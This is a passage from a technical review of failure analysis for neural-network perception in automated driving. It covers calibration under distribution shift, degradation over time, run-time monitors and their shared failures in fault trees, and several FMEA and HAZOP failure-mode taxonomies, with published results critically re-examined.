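Guo, Pleiss and colleagues found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated. Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw scores by one fixed number before converting them into confidences. A number above 1 makes the network less confident without changing which class scores highest. Engineers choose the number using held-out examples, usually from the same source as the training data.

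In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections fell short under distribution shift. The problem was still open in 2025, when *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* compared the available methods using 420 image classifiers trained for the study.

Beemelmanns and colleagues measured the effect on two detectors that draw three-dimensional boxes around road users, one using cameras and the other using LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. They fitted the corrections on 40% of the validation scenes in nuScenes, a public collection of city driving data, and tested them on the other 60%. They also tested on versions of the scenes with ten kinds of artificial corruption, each at three severities. The table gives the calibration error in percent.

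| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| One temperature for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Separate curve for each class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Separate curve, adjusted for unfamiliar inputs | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Beemelmanns and colleagues write that under corruption the standard corrections do little better than no correction. That is fair for the camera detector with a single temperature, but the separate curves removed 43% of the error for the camera and 69% for LiDAR. The gap between clean and corrupted data is a bigger worry for a fault tree. An analyst who had measured a 1.9% error on clean LiDAR scans would underestimate the error on corrupted scans by a factor of almost four. The researchers' own method, shown in the last row, adjusts confidence according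 to how unusual the detector's internal values are. It helped in almost every comparison, but here it improved little on the separate curves.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) fitted temperature scaling on clear satellite images and then added heavy cloud. The calibration error was 0.400 without temperature scaling and 0.403 with it. Replacing the last stage of the classifier with a different statistical model roughly halved the overconfidence at similar accuracy, but the classifier was still far from calibrated.

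Newer networks may not all have this problem. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent image classifiers had lower calibration errors on artificially corrupted images than on ordinary ones, while older designs had higher errors. Some of the recent networks are underconfident, which could explain the improvement. For example, a network with an average confidence score of 0.80 might be right 90% of the time. If corruption lowers its accuracy to 80% and the scores stay the same, the calibration error falls from 0.10 to zero, but the error rate doubles from 10% to 20%. A fault tree that still contains the old error rate then understates the network's error rate by half.

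### Evidence of decline over time

Corrupted images imitate a sudden shift, but slow decline is harder to study because it requires labelled data collected over many years. In *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026), a satellite-image classifier stayed within acceptable limits for about five years on average, and its drift became statistically significant after about six. For some training years, the data ended before the model had clearly failed, so these averages may be too low.

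Hospital data show faster losses. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026), clinical models lost between 2.6% and 11.5% of their performance within two years, depending on the training method. Models trained with one method lost only 1.8% over eight years but had the poorest worst-case performance. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which models built on a large pretrained network with fixed weights decline more steadily but are less accurate at the start. An FMEA that records only the rate of decline would favour the wrong model in such cases.

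Performance also declines quickly when someone is trying to make it decline. *DRIFT* (2026) reports that detectors of malicious internet domain names miss many more of them as the years pass after training. Unlike road users, the people who register these names have a strong reason to change the detector's inputs.

These figures show that performance can decline without any fault in the network, and that the speed of decline can differ severalfold between training methods. None of them comes from cameras on vehicles in service, so they don't give an analyst a rate of decline for a pedestrian detector.

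Engineers often split their data at random into training and test sets, which can hide the decline because both sets contain old and recent examples. *dashi* (2026), which introduces a software library for describing such shifts, warns that random splits can overstate how robust a model is, and that gradual losses may go unnoticed until someone revises the model. Testing only on the most recent data is a simple remedy, at least for changes that have already begun.

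How soon engineers notice silent degradation depends on how many of the network's answers they check. Suppose they know the right answers for a random sample, accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of noticing a rise in the error rate. They need to check about 40 answers to notice a rise from 2% to 10%, but about 1,400 to notice a rise from 2% to 3%. At 100 checks a week, noticing the large rise takes about three days and noticing the small one takes 14 weeks. The answers must also come from separate situations, not from consecutive video frames.

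Detectors of unusual inputs can react sooner because they don't need to know the correct answers. The detector in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) flagged 96.2% of drifting samples on average, but its inputs were computer programs, so the result may not apply to camera images. Detecting an unusual input is also different from detecting a wrong answer, which is a problem when a fault tree includes the detector as a safeguard for the network.

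### A wrong answer and a silent monitor

A run-time monitor is a separate check that tries to recognise, during use, when a network's output should not be trusted. In a fault tree, the monitor turns the basic event "wrong answer" into an AND gate. Harm now requires a wrong answer and a monitor that misses it:

$$P(\text{wrong and missed}) = P(\text{wrong}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{wrong})$$

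The second factor is the share of the network's wrong answers that the monitor misses. If a network has an error rate of 2% and engineers think the monitor misses 5% of errors, they would estimate that 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or 0.1%, of all answers are wrong and missed by the monitor.

Suppose the monitor is a threshold on the confidence score, and half of the wrong answers score above it. These all pass, so the result is at least 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%, ten times the figure in the tree. If distribution shift then raises the error rate to 10% and half of the wrong answers still pass, the result is 5%. An analyst who updated the error rate but kept the old figure for the monitor would calculate 0.5%.

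The formula is correct even if the network and the monitor fail together, but engineers may take its second factor from the wrong test. If the monitor recognised 95% of strange images in testing, its 5% miss rate applies to strange images and may differ from the rate at which it misses this network's errors.

### What monitors catch, and at what price

*Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) reports a detection rate close to the assumed 95%. Yang and Wang tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator and wrote a rule that any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must have a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector failed 31 times. The monitor caught 29 of these failures and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios.

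The rate of 93.5% overstates the monitor's performance, because Yang and Wang defined a failure by the same rule that the monitor checks. Even without that problem, 29 out of 31 is compatible with a true rate of 79%. In both misses, the detector assigned the pedestrian to another class, such as a statue, with high confidence. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the monitor did not check these. Yang and Wang suggest a further rule against classifying a real pedestrian as a statue, but a car on the road would have to identify the object as a pedestrian before it could apply that rule.

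Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, set monitors the harder task of recognising frames in which a LiDAR detector has missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead. Of the 6,019 test frames, 918 contained a miss. *TRIM* compares monitors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen frame with a miss gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen one without, so guessing gives 0.5.

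A monitor based on the detector's highest confidence score reached 0.436, worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues think this is because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to include one with a very high score. Their best monitor used summaries of the detector's internal values over four frames and reached 0.704, compared with 0.686 for a single frame.

If this monitor is set to miss only 5% of the bad frames, as assumed in the fault tree, it also raises an alarm on 76% of the good ones. It would then flag about 4,740 of the 6,019 frames and still miss 46 bad ones. Even a setting that catches only 50% of the bad frames raises alarms on 24% of the good ones, and a car that braked at every alarm would hardly move. The monitor therefore needs its own worksheet rows, one for missed errors and one for false alarms, since sudden braking on a clear motorway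 is also dangerous.

Monitors do better if engineers train them on the detector's mistakes. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) compared how well several methods could tell when a detector had missed a person in a photograph. Methods that look for unfamiliar images scored between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing, because the detector mostly missed people in ordinary photographs. A monitor trained on labelled failures, which also used a second, general-purpose image network, scored 0.929.

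With the monitor's threshold set for 5% false alarms, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3%. It still missed 15.5% of the people in those images.

The gain was smaller on unfamiliar images. With the same threshold, the share of people found in images with rain, snow or fog rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Averaged over six kinds of unfamiliar image, including cartoons and sketches, it rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. In their conclusion, Zimmermann and colleagues claim 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, but their own results contradict this.

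### Do the network and the monitor fail on the same inputs?

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured the output of the AND gate directly. They trained a network to find the runway in images from a landing aircraft and counted the images on which the network was wrong and the monitor silent. They used three monitors:

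- A position monitor checks whether the aircraft is within the planned approach, using data that would come from other sensors.
- An image monitor checks brightness, colour saturation and two other simple properties of the picture.
- A feature monitor compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections.

On 2,212 synthetic test images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time, partly because the test demanded a very accurate position. Each monitor alone caught between 20% and 23% of the errors. Together they caught 48%, close to what three independent monitors would catch, so they mostly caught different errors. They accepted wrong outputs on 10.5% of all images. They also rejected correct outputs on 31% of all images, and Dario and colleagues consider such losses too high for safety-critical systems.

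The researchers then corrupted the images and tested the image monitor and the feature monitor again. The position monitor couldn't detect blur, since blur doesn't change where the aircraft is. All figures below are shares of all images.

| Images | Network wrong | Caught by image monitor | Caught by feature monitor | Wrong and missed by both | Right but rejected by either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
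| Clean | 20.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% | 13.1% | 20.2% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 38.6% | 6.0% | 6.2% | 27.5% | 21.4% |
| Noise, strongest | 81.6% | 81.6% | 4.7% | 0% | 18.4% |

Under frosted blur, the network's error rate almost doubled and the share of errors that both monitors missed rose from 65% to 71%, so both factors in the AND gate increased.

Noise had opposite effects on the two monitors. The feature monitor missed 80% of the errors on clean images and 94% under the strongest noise. Dario and colleagues explain that this monitor depends on the network's internal values, so whatever disturbs the network disturbs the monitor too. Disturbances don't always make it miss more errors, though. Under extreme brightness it caught about a third of them, compared with 20% on clean images. The image monitor caught every error under strong noise by rejecting every image. That is safe if the pilot or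 another instrument can take over, but it means the network no longer contributes to the landing.

In a fault tree, a condition that both raises the error rate and weakens the monitor has to appear beneath both the wrong answer and the silent monitor, as a common cause. Suppose the inputs are normal 90% of the time, with an error rate of 2% and a monitor that misses 5% of the errors. In the other 10% of the time, rain raises the error rate to 10%, and the monitor misses half of the errors. The probability of an undetected error is then 0.9 × 0.02 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.0059. An analyst who first averages each factor over time gets an error rate of 2.8% and a miss rate of 9.5%, and multiplies them to get 0.0027. Both averages are correct, but their product is less than half the true figure because rain raises both rates at once.

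Monitors also degrade over time. In *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026), an anomaly detector built on 2015 data from a testbed raised three to four false alarms an hour on 2017 data from the same testbed, whose configuration had changed. Retraining was the most reliable fix. A change of surroundings can have a similar effect. An anomaly detector cited in *SPARC* (2026) scored 99.1% on one industrial benchmark and 71.0% on another in which background, lighting and viewpoint change after training. The benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so these changes explain only part of the gap.

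One way to depend less on a network's own signals is to compare its output with that of a network using a different sensor. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested this on a car in a car park. The camera network classified a box with a poster of a car on it as a truck. The LiDAR network did not classify the box as a vehicle, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. Such a comparison only helps if the two networks make different mistakes. The researchers used staged scenes, did not report detection or false-alarm rates, and had not tried the planned switch to a simpler backup system.

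Another approach is to act cautiously without waiting for an alarm. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) apply this to a simulated cruise control that estimates its lane position and the distance to the car ahead from camera images. For each estimate, their program calculates the range of real situations that could have produced it and gives the controller the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had previously ended in a safety violation, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the other 12 failures to real situations outside the calculated range. The program learned that range from data, so the range can become outdated without warning, just as the network can.

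## What lists of failure modes have been drawn up?

Most published lists of failure modes for neural networks start from the output, because engineers decide its format before they train anything. Others start from weaknesses that neural networks share, or from the steps engineers take to build one. An analyst who starts from the output will write different FMEA rows for the same pedestrian detector than one who starts from the training data.

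### Confusing one class with another

Salay, Angus and Czarnecki proposed classification FMEA in 2019 and tried it on a driving case study. The analyst starts with confusions between classes and works out what the vehicle would do as a result. According to the survey *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), the method can identify a perception network's failure modes and their levels of risk.

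A list of confusions is easy to generate. A network with $n$ classes can confuse them in $n(n-1)$ ways, because taking a pedestrian for a signpost is a different mistake from taking a signpost for a pedestrian. Suppose a detector has four classes: pedestrian, cyclist, car and signpost. If "nothing there" counts as a fifth, missed detections and false alarms are confusions too, and the list has 5 × 4 = 20 rows. Four of them could read as follows:

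| Really there | Reported | What the car does | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | Signpost | Expects the object to stay where it is | Hits the pedestrian, who steps into the road |
| Signpost | Pedestrian | Slows down without need | Car behind runs into it |
| Pedestrian | Cyclist | Expects faster movement | Brakes too early, or for the wrong spot |
| Pedestrian | Nothing | Drives on | Hits the pedestrian |

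The analyst can't forget a row, which is an advantage over brainstorming. Filling in the last two columns is harder because it requires knowing how the rest of the car uses the class, and the effect also depends on where the pedestrian is standing. For a detector with 21 classes, like the one Hu used, the list would have 420 rows, so the analyst would have to group classes that the car treats alike.

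### Guidewords for a camera

A list of confusions between classes leaves out errors in timing and in quantities such as lane curvature. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) covers these with the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. In a HAZOP, a team applies a fixed set of words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", to each flow through a plant's pipework to find ways the flow could depart from the design.

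Molloy and McDermid started from the eleven classical guidewords. They dropped "before" and "after", because the order in which a camera system identifies objects matters less than what it believes is there, and added "intermittent". That left ten:

| Guideword | Meaning for camera perception |
|---|---|
| No or not | Fails to identify a relevant element of the scene |
| More | Identifies more elements than are relevant |
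| Less | Identifies fewer elements than are relevant |
| As well as | Identifies an element that isn't there |
| Part of | Fails to identify an element that is there |
| Other than / instead | Assigns the wrong class |
| Reverse | Gets a sign wrong, such as towards instead of away |
| Early | Identifies an object sooner than necessary and may trigger a needless response |
| Late | Identifies an object too late for safe behaviour |
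| Intermittent | Identifies an element in some images but not in others, or keeps changing its class |

Several of these words overlap. "No or not" and "part of" both describe missed detections, and Molloy and McDermid accept that, with experience, some of the words may reduce to false positives and false negatives. They would keep "more" and "less" for errors in counting.

They illustrate the words with real mistakes. One Tesla mistook a cloud formation for a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another mistook the moon for an amber traffic light ("other than"). The most serious case is the fatal crash of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona. The system identified Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian only 1.2 seconds before the impact ("late"), after repeatedly changing her class ("intermittent"). The changes were dangerous because another part of the software was designed to discard an object's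 past movement whenever the object was reclassified. As a result, the system at one point predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes instead of across the road.

Molloy and McDermid then worked through part of an automated lane-keeping system on paper. For each quantity that the camera has to supply, they applied the guidewords that seemed relevant and considered the consequences on motorways, on other main roads and in town. Three of their rows, shortened:

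| Quantity | Guideword | Deviation | Where | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivable area | As well as | An extra area counts as drivable | Town | Car drives in a cycle lane or on the pavement |
| Lane markings | More | System finds more markings than exist | Main road | Car drives across oncoming lanes |
| Lane curvature | Reverse | System reports the bend the wrong way round | Main road | Car crosses traffic lanes and may collide |

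"Reverse" is useful even when the deviation is physically impossible, such as a negative distance to the car in front. Molloy and McDermid turn such cases into a requirement that the system reject the value. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths, partly because it failed to respond to impossible values.

The worksheets also show how much a guideword method depends on the people using it. Applying ten guidewords to the first five quantities in lane centring gives 50 possible combinations, and Molloy and McDermid filled in 21. None of the 21 uses "early" or "late", although the Uber crash was their example of a late detection. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 15 metres during a half-second delay in detecting a bend. In the row for too little curvature, the deviation is given as "more than actual", while the hazard column correctly describes understeering. This looks like a copying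 mistake, which is easy to make with so many similar rows.

A bigger problem is that the causes column includes "incorrect interpretation of camera data" for all 21 combinations. In a system that uses a neural network to interpret the images, this entry covers every error the network could make, so the worksheet gives a lot of detail about the effects of those errors and almost none about where they come from.

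### Failures of a function

Car makers have a standard list of failure modes in the FMEA handbook that VDA publishes with its American counterpart, AIAG. It gives seven ways any function can fail: no function, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, exceeding and delayed function. *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) examines whether engineers could use the same list for a whole system, including its AI components.

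Their main step is to separate continuous outputs, such as a distance, from categorical outputs, such as the type of a traffic sign. Their case study is a cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic signs. The examples below are invented for such a feature.

| Failure mode | Distance to the car ahead | Speed limit read from a sign |
|---|---|---|
| No function | No distance | No limit, although there is a sign |
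| Partial | Distances only up to 40 m | Wrong limit |
| Degraded | Error grows as the sensor ages | Not used |
| Intermittent | Distance drops out and returns | Limit drops out and returns |
| Unintended | Distance to a car that isn't there | Limit without a sign |
| Exceeding | Value above the permitted range | Not used |
| Delayed | Correct distance, too late | Correct limit, after the car has passed the sign |
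| Early | Correct distance, too soon | Correct limit, before it applies |

Campean and colleagues leave out degraded and exceeding function for categorical outputs because a sign reading, unlike a pressure, can't be slightly too high. It is either the right class or the wrong one, and they count a wrong one as partial function. Reading 30 as 40 therefore shares a row with reading 30 as 130, although the second error is far more dangerous. A classification FMEA would list the two errors separately.

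Dropping the degraded mode is reasonable for a single reading. A sign reader can still get worse over the years, but that decline, like any silent degradation, belongs in the occurrence column.

They added "early function" to the handbook's seven failure modes. Engineers could already have recorded an early output as unintended or intermittent function, but different teams might have chosen different categories for the same event. Late outputs are similarly ambiguous, because a delay that the system can compensate for could count as intermittent function and a long one as no function. The engineer therefore has to know the effect before naming the failure mode.

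Campean and colleagues also follow the handbook's rule that a wrong input counts as a failure of the preceding function. This works for a pump that receives too little oil. It is less helpful if snow covers half of a speed sign, because the camera delivers an accurate picture and no preceding function has failed. The failure then counts as the network's, although its cause is outside the car.

### A failure mode made of many frames

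A single wrong output is often harmless. If a detector misses a parked car in one frame and finds it in the next, the planner just brakes slightly harder. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes failures as patterns over a stretch of driving, for example a detector missing an object within 20 metres in at least 30% of the states. Such a pattern is hazardous only in certain situations, such as when the car is waiting to turn left while another car approaches.

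*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) develops this idea into an error model, STEAM, and a method, MoSAFE. In STEAM, a component's failure mode is a set of error sequences, defined by how long or how large the errors are. Analysts use MoSAFE to find the dangerous sequences by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour.

In the example, an automatic speed control approaches a parked car at 15 m/s (54 km/h). It is supposed to brake gently, at 1 m/s², and stop 5 metres behind the parked car, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 frames at ten frames a second. The dangerous behaviour is an interruption in braking, during which the moving car accelerates at up to 1 m/s². Afterwards it can brake at up to 8 m/s².

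How long may the interruption last? Suppose it starts when the car's speed is $v$ and lasts $\tau$ seconds. At that moment the parked car is $v^2/2 + 5$ metres away, because gentle braking from speed $v$ takes $v^2/2$ metres. During the interruption the car covers $v\tau + \tau^2/2$ metres and reaches speed $v + \tau$. Full braking from there takes $(v+\tau)^2/16$ metres. The cars just touch if

$$\frac{v^2}{2} + 5 \;=\; v\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{2} + \frac{(v+\tau)^2}{16}$$

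The smallest $\tau$ that satisfies this equation is 1.97 seconds, the limit Czarnecki and Kuwajima give. It occurs at $v$ = 2.5 m/s, so the worst moment for this failure is when the car has slowed to about 9 km/h and is 8 metres from the obstacle. Without the equation, an analyst might have expected the worst moment to be at high speed.

Longer interruptions can cause harder impacts. The next table gives the shortest interruption that can lead to a crash of each severity. The severity classes run from S0, the mildest, to S3, the worst, and come from injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants.

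| Severity | Impact speed | Shortest interruption |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | Up to 5.3 m/s | 1.97 s |
| S1 | Above 5.3 m/s | 2.29 s |
| S2 | Above 7.8 m/s | 2.76 s |
| S3 | Above 10.3 m/s | 3.57 s |

The last limit looks slightly too high. Under the same assumptions, a 3.4-second interruption that starts at 7.0 m/s ends in an impact at 10.4 m/s, which is already S3. Czarnecki and Kuwajima also give this limit as 36 frames in one place and 35 in another. The difference is small, but such a limit should err on the safe side.

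The next step is to trace the braking interruption back through the components one at a time. The planner stops braking when the tracker, a program that follows objects from frame to frame, reports no car ahead. A braking interruption of 19 frames therefore corresponds to 19 frames without a tracked car. The tracker keeps reporting an object until the detector has missed it several times in a row, so it can hide some of the detector's misses but never adds any.

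The exact set of dangerous detector errors is hard to write down, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use all sequences with at least 19 missed frames out of 150, a larger set that is easy to describe and certain to contain every dangerous one. Some of these sequences are harmless, such as those with 19 scattered misses that the tracker bridges. But fewer than 19 misses can't cause a collision in this model, as long as the system measures speed and distance correctly.

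The detector's failure mode is then "misses the parked car in 19 or more of 150 frames". This is a much better entry than "missed detection", because the average miss rate is a poor predictor of how often this failure occurs. Suppose a detector misses parked cars in 5% of frames. If the misses were independent, 19 or more would occur in about one approach in 5,000. If the detector instead misses one parked car in 20 for the entire approach and detects all the others in every frame, the average is still 5%, but the failure occurs in one approach in 20.

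Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method in a detailed simulator on an existing driving program with a LiDAR detector. The model, once fitted to that vehicle, predicted that up to 16 missed frames in a row would be safe, 7 because the car could compensate by braking harder and 9 because the tracker would bridge them. They then suppressed detections for different numbers of frames, with 100 runs each. There were no collisions with 23 missed frames, collisions in 17% of runs with 24, and collisions in every run with 27.

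The model therefore erred on the safe side by seven frames, mainly because it assumed maximum acceleration during the interruption. But 100 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of 3%. The researchers also used the model to choose the worst moment for the missed frames, so these runs would not have revealed a worse moment that the model had not identified.

The size of an error matters as much as its duration. If the car brakes 14% less than required throughout the approach, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 centimetres, because the control keeps correcting. Even at half the required braking, the overshoot stays below 2 metres, within the 5-metre gap. A worksheet that listed "insufficient braking" without an amount would give these cases the same severity as a crash.

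The backward reasoning ends at the detector. Analysts can write down what a tracker does with its input, but nobody can describe the set of images that make a network miss a car in 19 frames. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore measure how often the pattern occurs in tests under different conditions. They argue that engineers can use these rates to show safety statistically without knowing what triggers the misses, although ISO 21448 asks for the triggering conditions. They seem right that the cause of a particular miss often cannot be established, but their argument depends on dividing the conditions well, because averaging hides the high miss rate for crouching pedestrians unless they are a separate category.

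The method also takes a lot of work, since every dangerous behaviour must be modelled for every relevant situation. Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled several more situations, including a car merging in front and a junction with a stop sign. They left steering errors to future work.

### Lists that start from the network's weaknesses

In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), who work at Bosch, start from the causes of failure. They define a safety concern as the source of a functional insufficiency in a network. A triggering condition then turns the insufficiency into a wrong output, which may or may not lead to dangerous behaviour. In one of their examples, a network was not trained on a certain road sign that requires drivers to stop. The missing training data are the concern, the appearance of the sign is the triggering condition,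 and the failure to recognise it is the wrong output. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires stopping, the car still stops and no harm is done.

They start with sources because the same wrong output can need different remedies. A car may miss a stop sign because the design is unfamiliar or because someone has put a sticker on the sign that causes the network to misclassify it. An output-based list puts both failures in one row, even though more training images of the new design would help with the first and might do nothing about the second.

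The catalogue contains fourteen concerns in four groups: the open world the car drives in, the data, the characteristics of the network, and how engineers analyse and evaluate it. The first two are that nobody can fully specify the operating domain and that the data never cover it completely, particularly the rare events that do great harm.

The catalogue also shows a gap in the classification FMEA. Abrecht and colleagues point out that many data sets predate electric scooters, so a detector would generally classify scooter riders as pedestrians. An analyst who generates rows from the detector's own classes will never write "scooter rider taken for a pedestrian", because scooter riders are not one of the classes. The error matters because the car would predict walking pace for someone travelling at 20 km/h.

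The concerns are harder to use as rows in an FMEA. Every camera network in traffic has an incompletely specified domain and incomplete data, so an occurrence rank would be meaningless. The concerns work better as headings under which a team records what it has done about each. Abrecht and colleagues compiled them in discussions with safety experts and expanded an earlier list of nine, partly by dividing existing entries. They limit the catalogue to perception networks without feedback loops, so it doesn't cover decision networks.

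In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) use a shorter list of five limitations from earlier work on driving perception. They assess each one twice, once for hazards and once for deliberate attacks. The table gives the hazard and one of the attacks for each limitation, with their rating of the attack's risk.

| What the network lacks | Hazard | Attack | Risk of attack |
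|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Attacker presents an object the network has never seen | High |
| Efficiency | Responds too late for the car to brake | Attacker makes the scene change rapidly, for example with flickering lights | Medium |
| Explainability | Hides failure modes from engineers | Attacker causes misclassifications that nobody can trace | Medium |
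| Plausibility | Reports impossible objects, and the car swerves or brakes | Attacker inserts an object that makes no sense in the scene | Medium |
| Robustness | Misclassifies inputs made to deceive it | Attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle, and the network sees an empty road | High |

Considering attacks adds failure modes that would never come up in a study of accidents. It makes sense to analyze attacks and accidents together, since the same sensitivity to small changes in an image can cause an accident or help an attacker.

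The hazard ratings are less convincing. Pavlitska and colleagues use the ISO 26262 procedure for malfunctions, although most of these limitations are not malfunctions. They also make different assumptions about the driver in different rows. For implausible outputs, they assume a driver may be able to regain control, while for attacks they assume a car at automation Level 4 or above, which has no driver to fall back on. Both can be true, since the assessment covers Level 3 cars, which can ask a driver to take over, as well as Level 4 cars, which manage without one. But the resulting ratings are not comparable. If both rows assumed a Level 4 car, implausible outputs would look more serious.

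Explainability doesn't fit the format. Pavlitska and colleagues give its absence a hazard row like the others, though they acknowledge that it is not directly hazardous. When a network brakes too late, the lack of an explanation makes it harder for engineers to find out why, but it doesn't cause the late braking.

### An FMEA of the making of a network

*Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025), by Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, applies the process FMEA, a method common in factories, to machine learning. Most of them work at the self-driving company Torc Robotics, and Seifert works at the testing company TÜV Rheinland. ISO/IEC TR 5469 already lists a process-level FMEA among its methods, but Schmitt and colleagues found little guidance there on how to do one.

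They divide the work into eleven steps: collect data requests, collect data, ingest data, validate data, preprocess data, train the model, tune it, analyse it, deploy it, validate it, and analyse feedback from its use. They name between three and six possible failures for each step, 37 in total, and propose mitigations. A ready-made template arranges this material as a worksheet, in which the team adds its own ranks for severity, occurrence and detection. Two of the 37 failures are:

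| Step | What can go wrong | Why it matters | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocess data | Engineers normalise or scale the data incorrectly | Relationships in the data become distorted | Automate feature engineering |
| Validate model | Test data depend on other data or derive from them | The model looks more reliable than it is | Collect and curate independent test data |

The row on test data is excellent because the mistake is common and specific, its effect is clear, and the mitigation would remove it. An assessor could check for the mistake by asking which drives the test images came from.

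The row on scaling is much weaker. Suppose the training program divides all pixel values by 255 and the software in the car doesn't. The network then receives numbers 255 times larger than in training. The proposed mitigation, automated feature engineering, in which a program creates and evaluates new input quantities, wouldn't reveal this. Running the same image through both programs and comparing the numbers would. Other mitigations also don't fit the failures they are meant to address. Schmitt and colleagues propose tuning the model's settings for a wrong choice of algorithm, and documenting all transformations for inadequate features. Documentation helps engineers find the problem later but doesn't make the features better.

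Still, a completed worksheet can show a lot about how a team made its network. It can show that someone thought about outdated data, that the team can return to the previous version after a bad update, and that the network doesn't keep learning on the road without new tests. If something goes wrong in the field, the team can search the rows for the step that failed. Most of these points can be checked against records, unlike a row that reads "lack of generalisation".

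The worksheet can't establish how the network behaves. In a factory, engineers know how a process failure affects the product. For example, a worn drill makes a hole too narrow, and they can calculate how narrow it can be before a bolt no longer fits. Nobody can similarly calculate how many pedestrians a detector will miss because the data team collected too few pictures of people crouching. The row for incomplete data collection lists the effect as an incomplete training set, which is another fact about the process, so there is little basis for the severity rank.

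Even a perfect process does not fully determine how the network behaves. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the examples in random order, so a team that runs the same pipeline twice gets two different networks. These may have similar error rates but miss different pedestrians, even though their process worksheets would be identical.

Schmitt and colleagues wrote in their first paper that a proof of concept was still to come. In a follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues match the worksheets to the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 21448 and other documents, and discuss their use in aerospace, industrial robotics and defence. They conclude that the method has matured into a practical toolset. Matching the worksheets to the standards will save teams work when they prepare for an assessment, but it isn't evidence that networks made this way have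 fewer dangerous errors. Comparing projects that use the method with projects that don't would provide better evidence.

### One pedestrian detector, three lists

The table shows how much the choice of list matters by applying the ten guidewords, the five limitations and the eleven process steps to a detector that finds pedestrians in camera images and estimates which way they are walking. An entry means that an analyst using only that list would probably have written the row. A dash means that the list gives no particular reason to think of it.

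| Problem | Guidewords | Limitations | Process steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector misses a pedestrian in conditions that the training data lack | No or not | Generalisation | Collect data |
| Detector reports a pedestrian too late because the computer is overloaded | Late | Efficiency | Deploy model |
| Detector reports a pedestrian floating in mid-air | As well as | Plausibility | – |
| Detector keeps finding and losing the same pedestrian | Intermittent | – | – |
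| Detector reports an approaching pedestrian as walking away | Reverse | – | – |
| A pattern on a jacket, designed to deceive the network, hides its wearer | – | Robustness | – |
| Test images come from the same drives as the training images | – | – | Validate model |
| Engineers can't restore the previous version after a bad update | – | – | Deploy model |

Five of the eight rows appear in only one list. Some of the dashes are debatable. The jacket leads to a missed detection, so an analyst using the guidewords would have a row for that effect, but probably not one for someone wearing the pattern on purpose. One could blame almost any wrong answer on poor generalisation, including the reversed walking direction, but the word wouldn't make an analyst think of directions.

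The rows unique to the process steps cover errors in the evidence about the detector. For example, if the test images came from the training drives, the team couldn't tell from the detector's output, and the occurrence ranks in all the other rows would be too low. A team with only an output-based list could fill in every row carefully and still get all of those ranks wrong.

Combining the lists therefore helps, and a team can apply ten guidewords and five limitations to one detector in an afternoon. MoSAFE would then make the "intermittent" row testable by giving the number of missed frames the car can tolerate.

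The first row of the combined list still covers the accident from the earlier example, in which a pedestrian bends down in fog to pick up a bag, only in general terms. The guidewords lead to a missed pedestrian, the limitations to unfamiliar conditions and the process steps to incomplete data, but none of them leads to a pedestrian bending down. To add a row for that specific case, somebody has to imagine it or find it among the detector's actual mistakes, by looking through them or by having a program group similar ones.

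## Can a list of failure modes be complete?

A list of failure modes with rows like "missed detection" can be complete by covering every kind of wrong output. To be complete, a list with rows like "bent pedestrian in fog" would have to cover every circumstance that produces wrong outputs. An engineer who says the team has considered every failure mode could mean either kind of completeness, and the two claims need very different evidence.

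### Why only one of the lists closes

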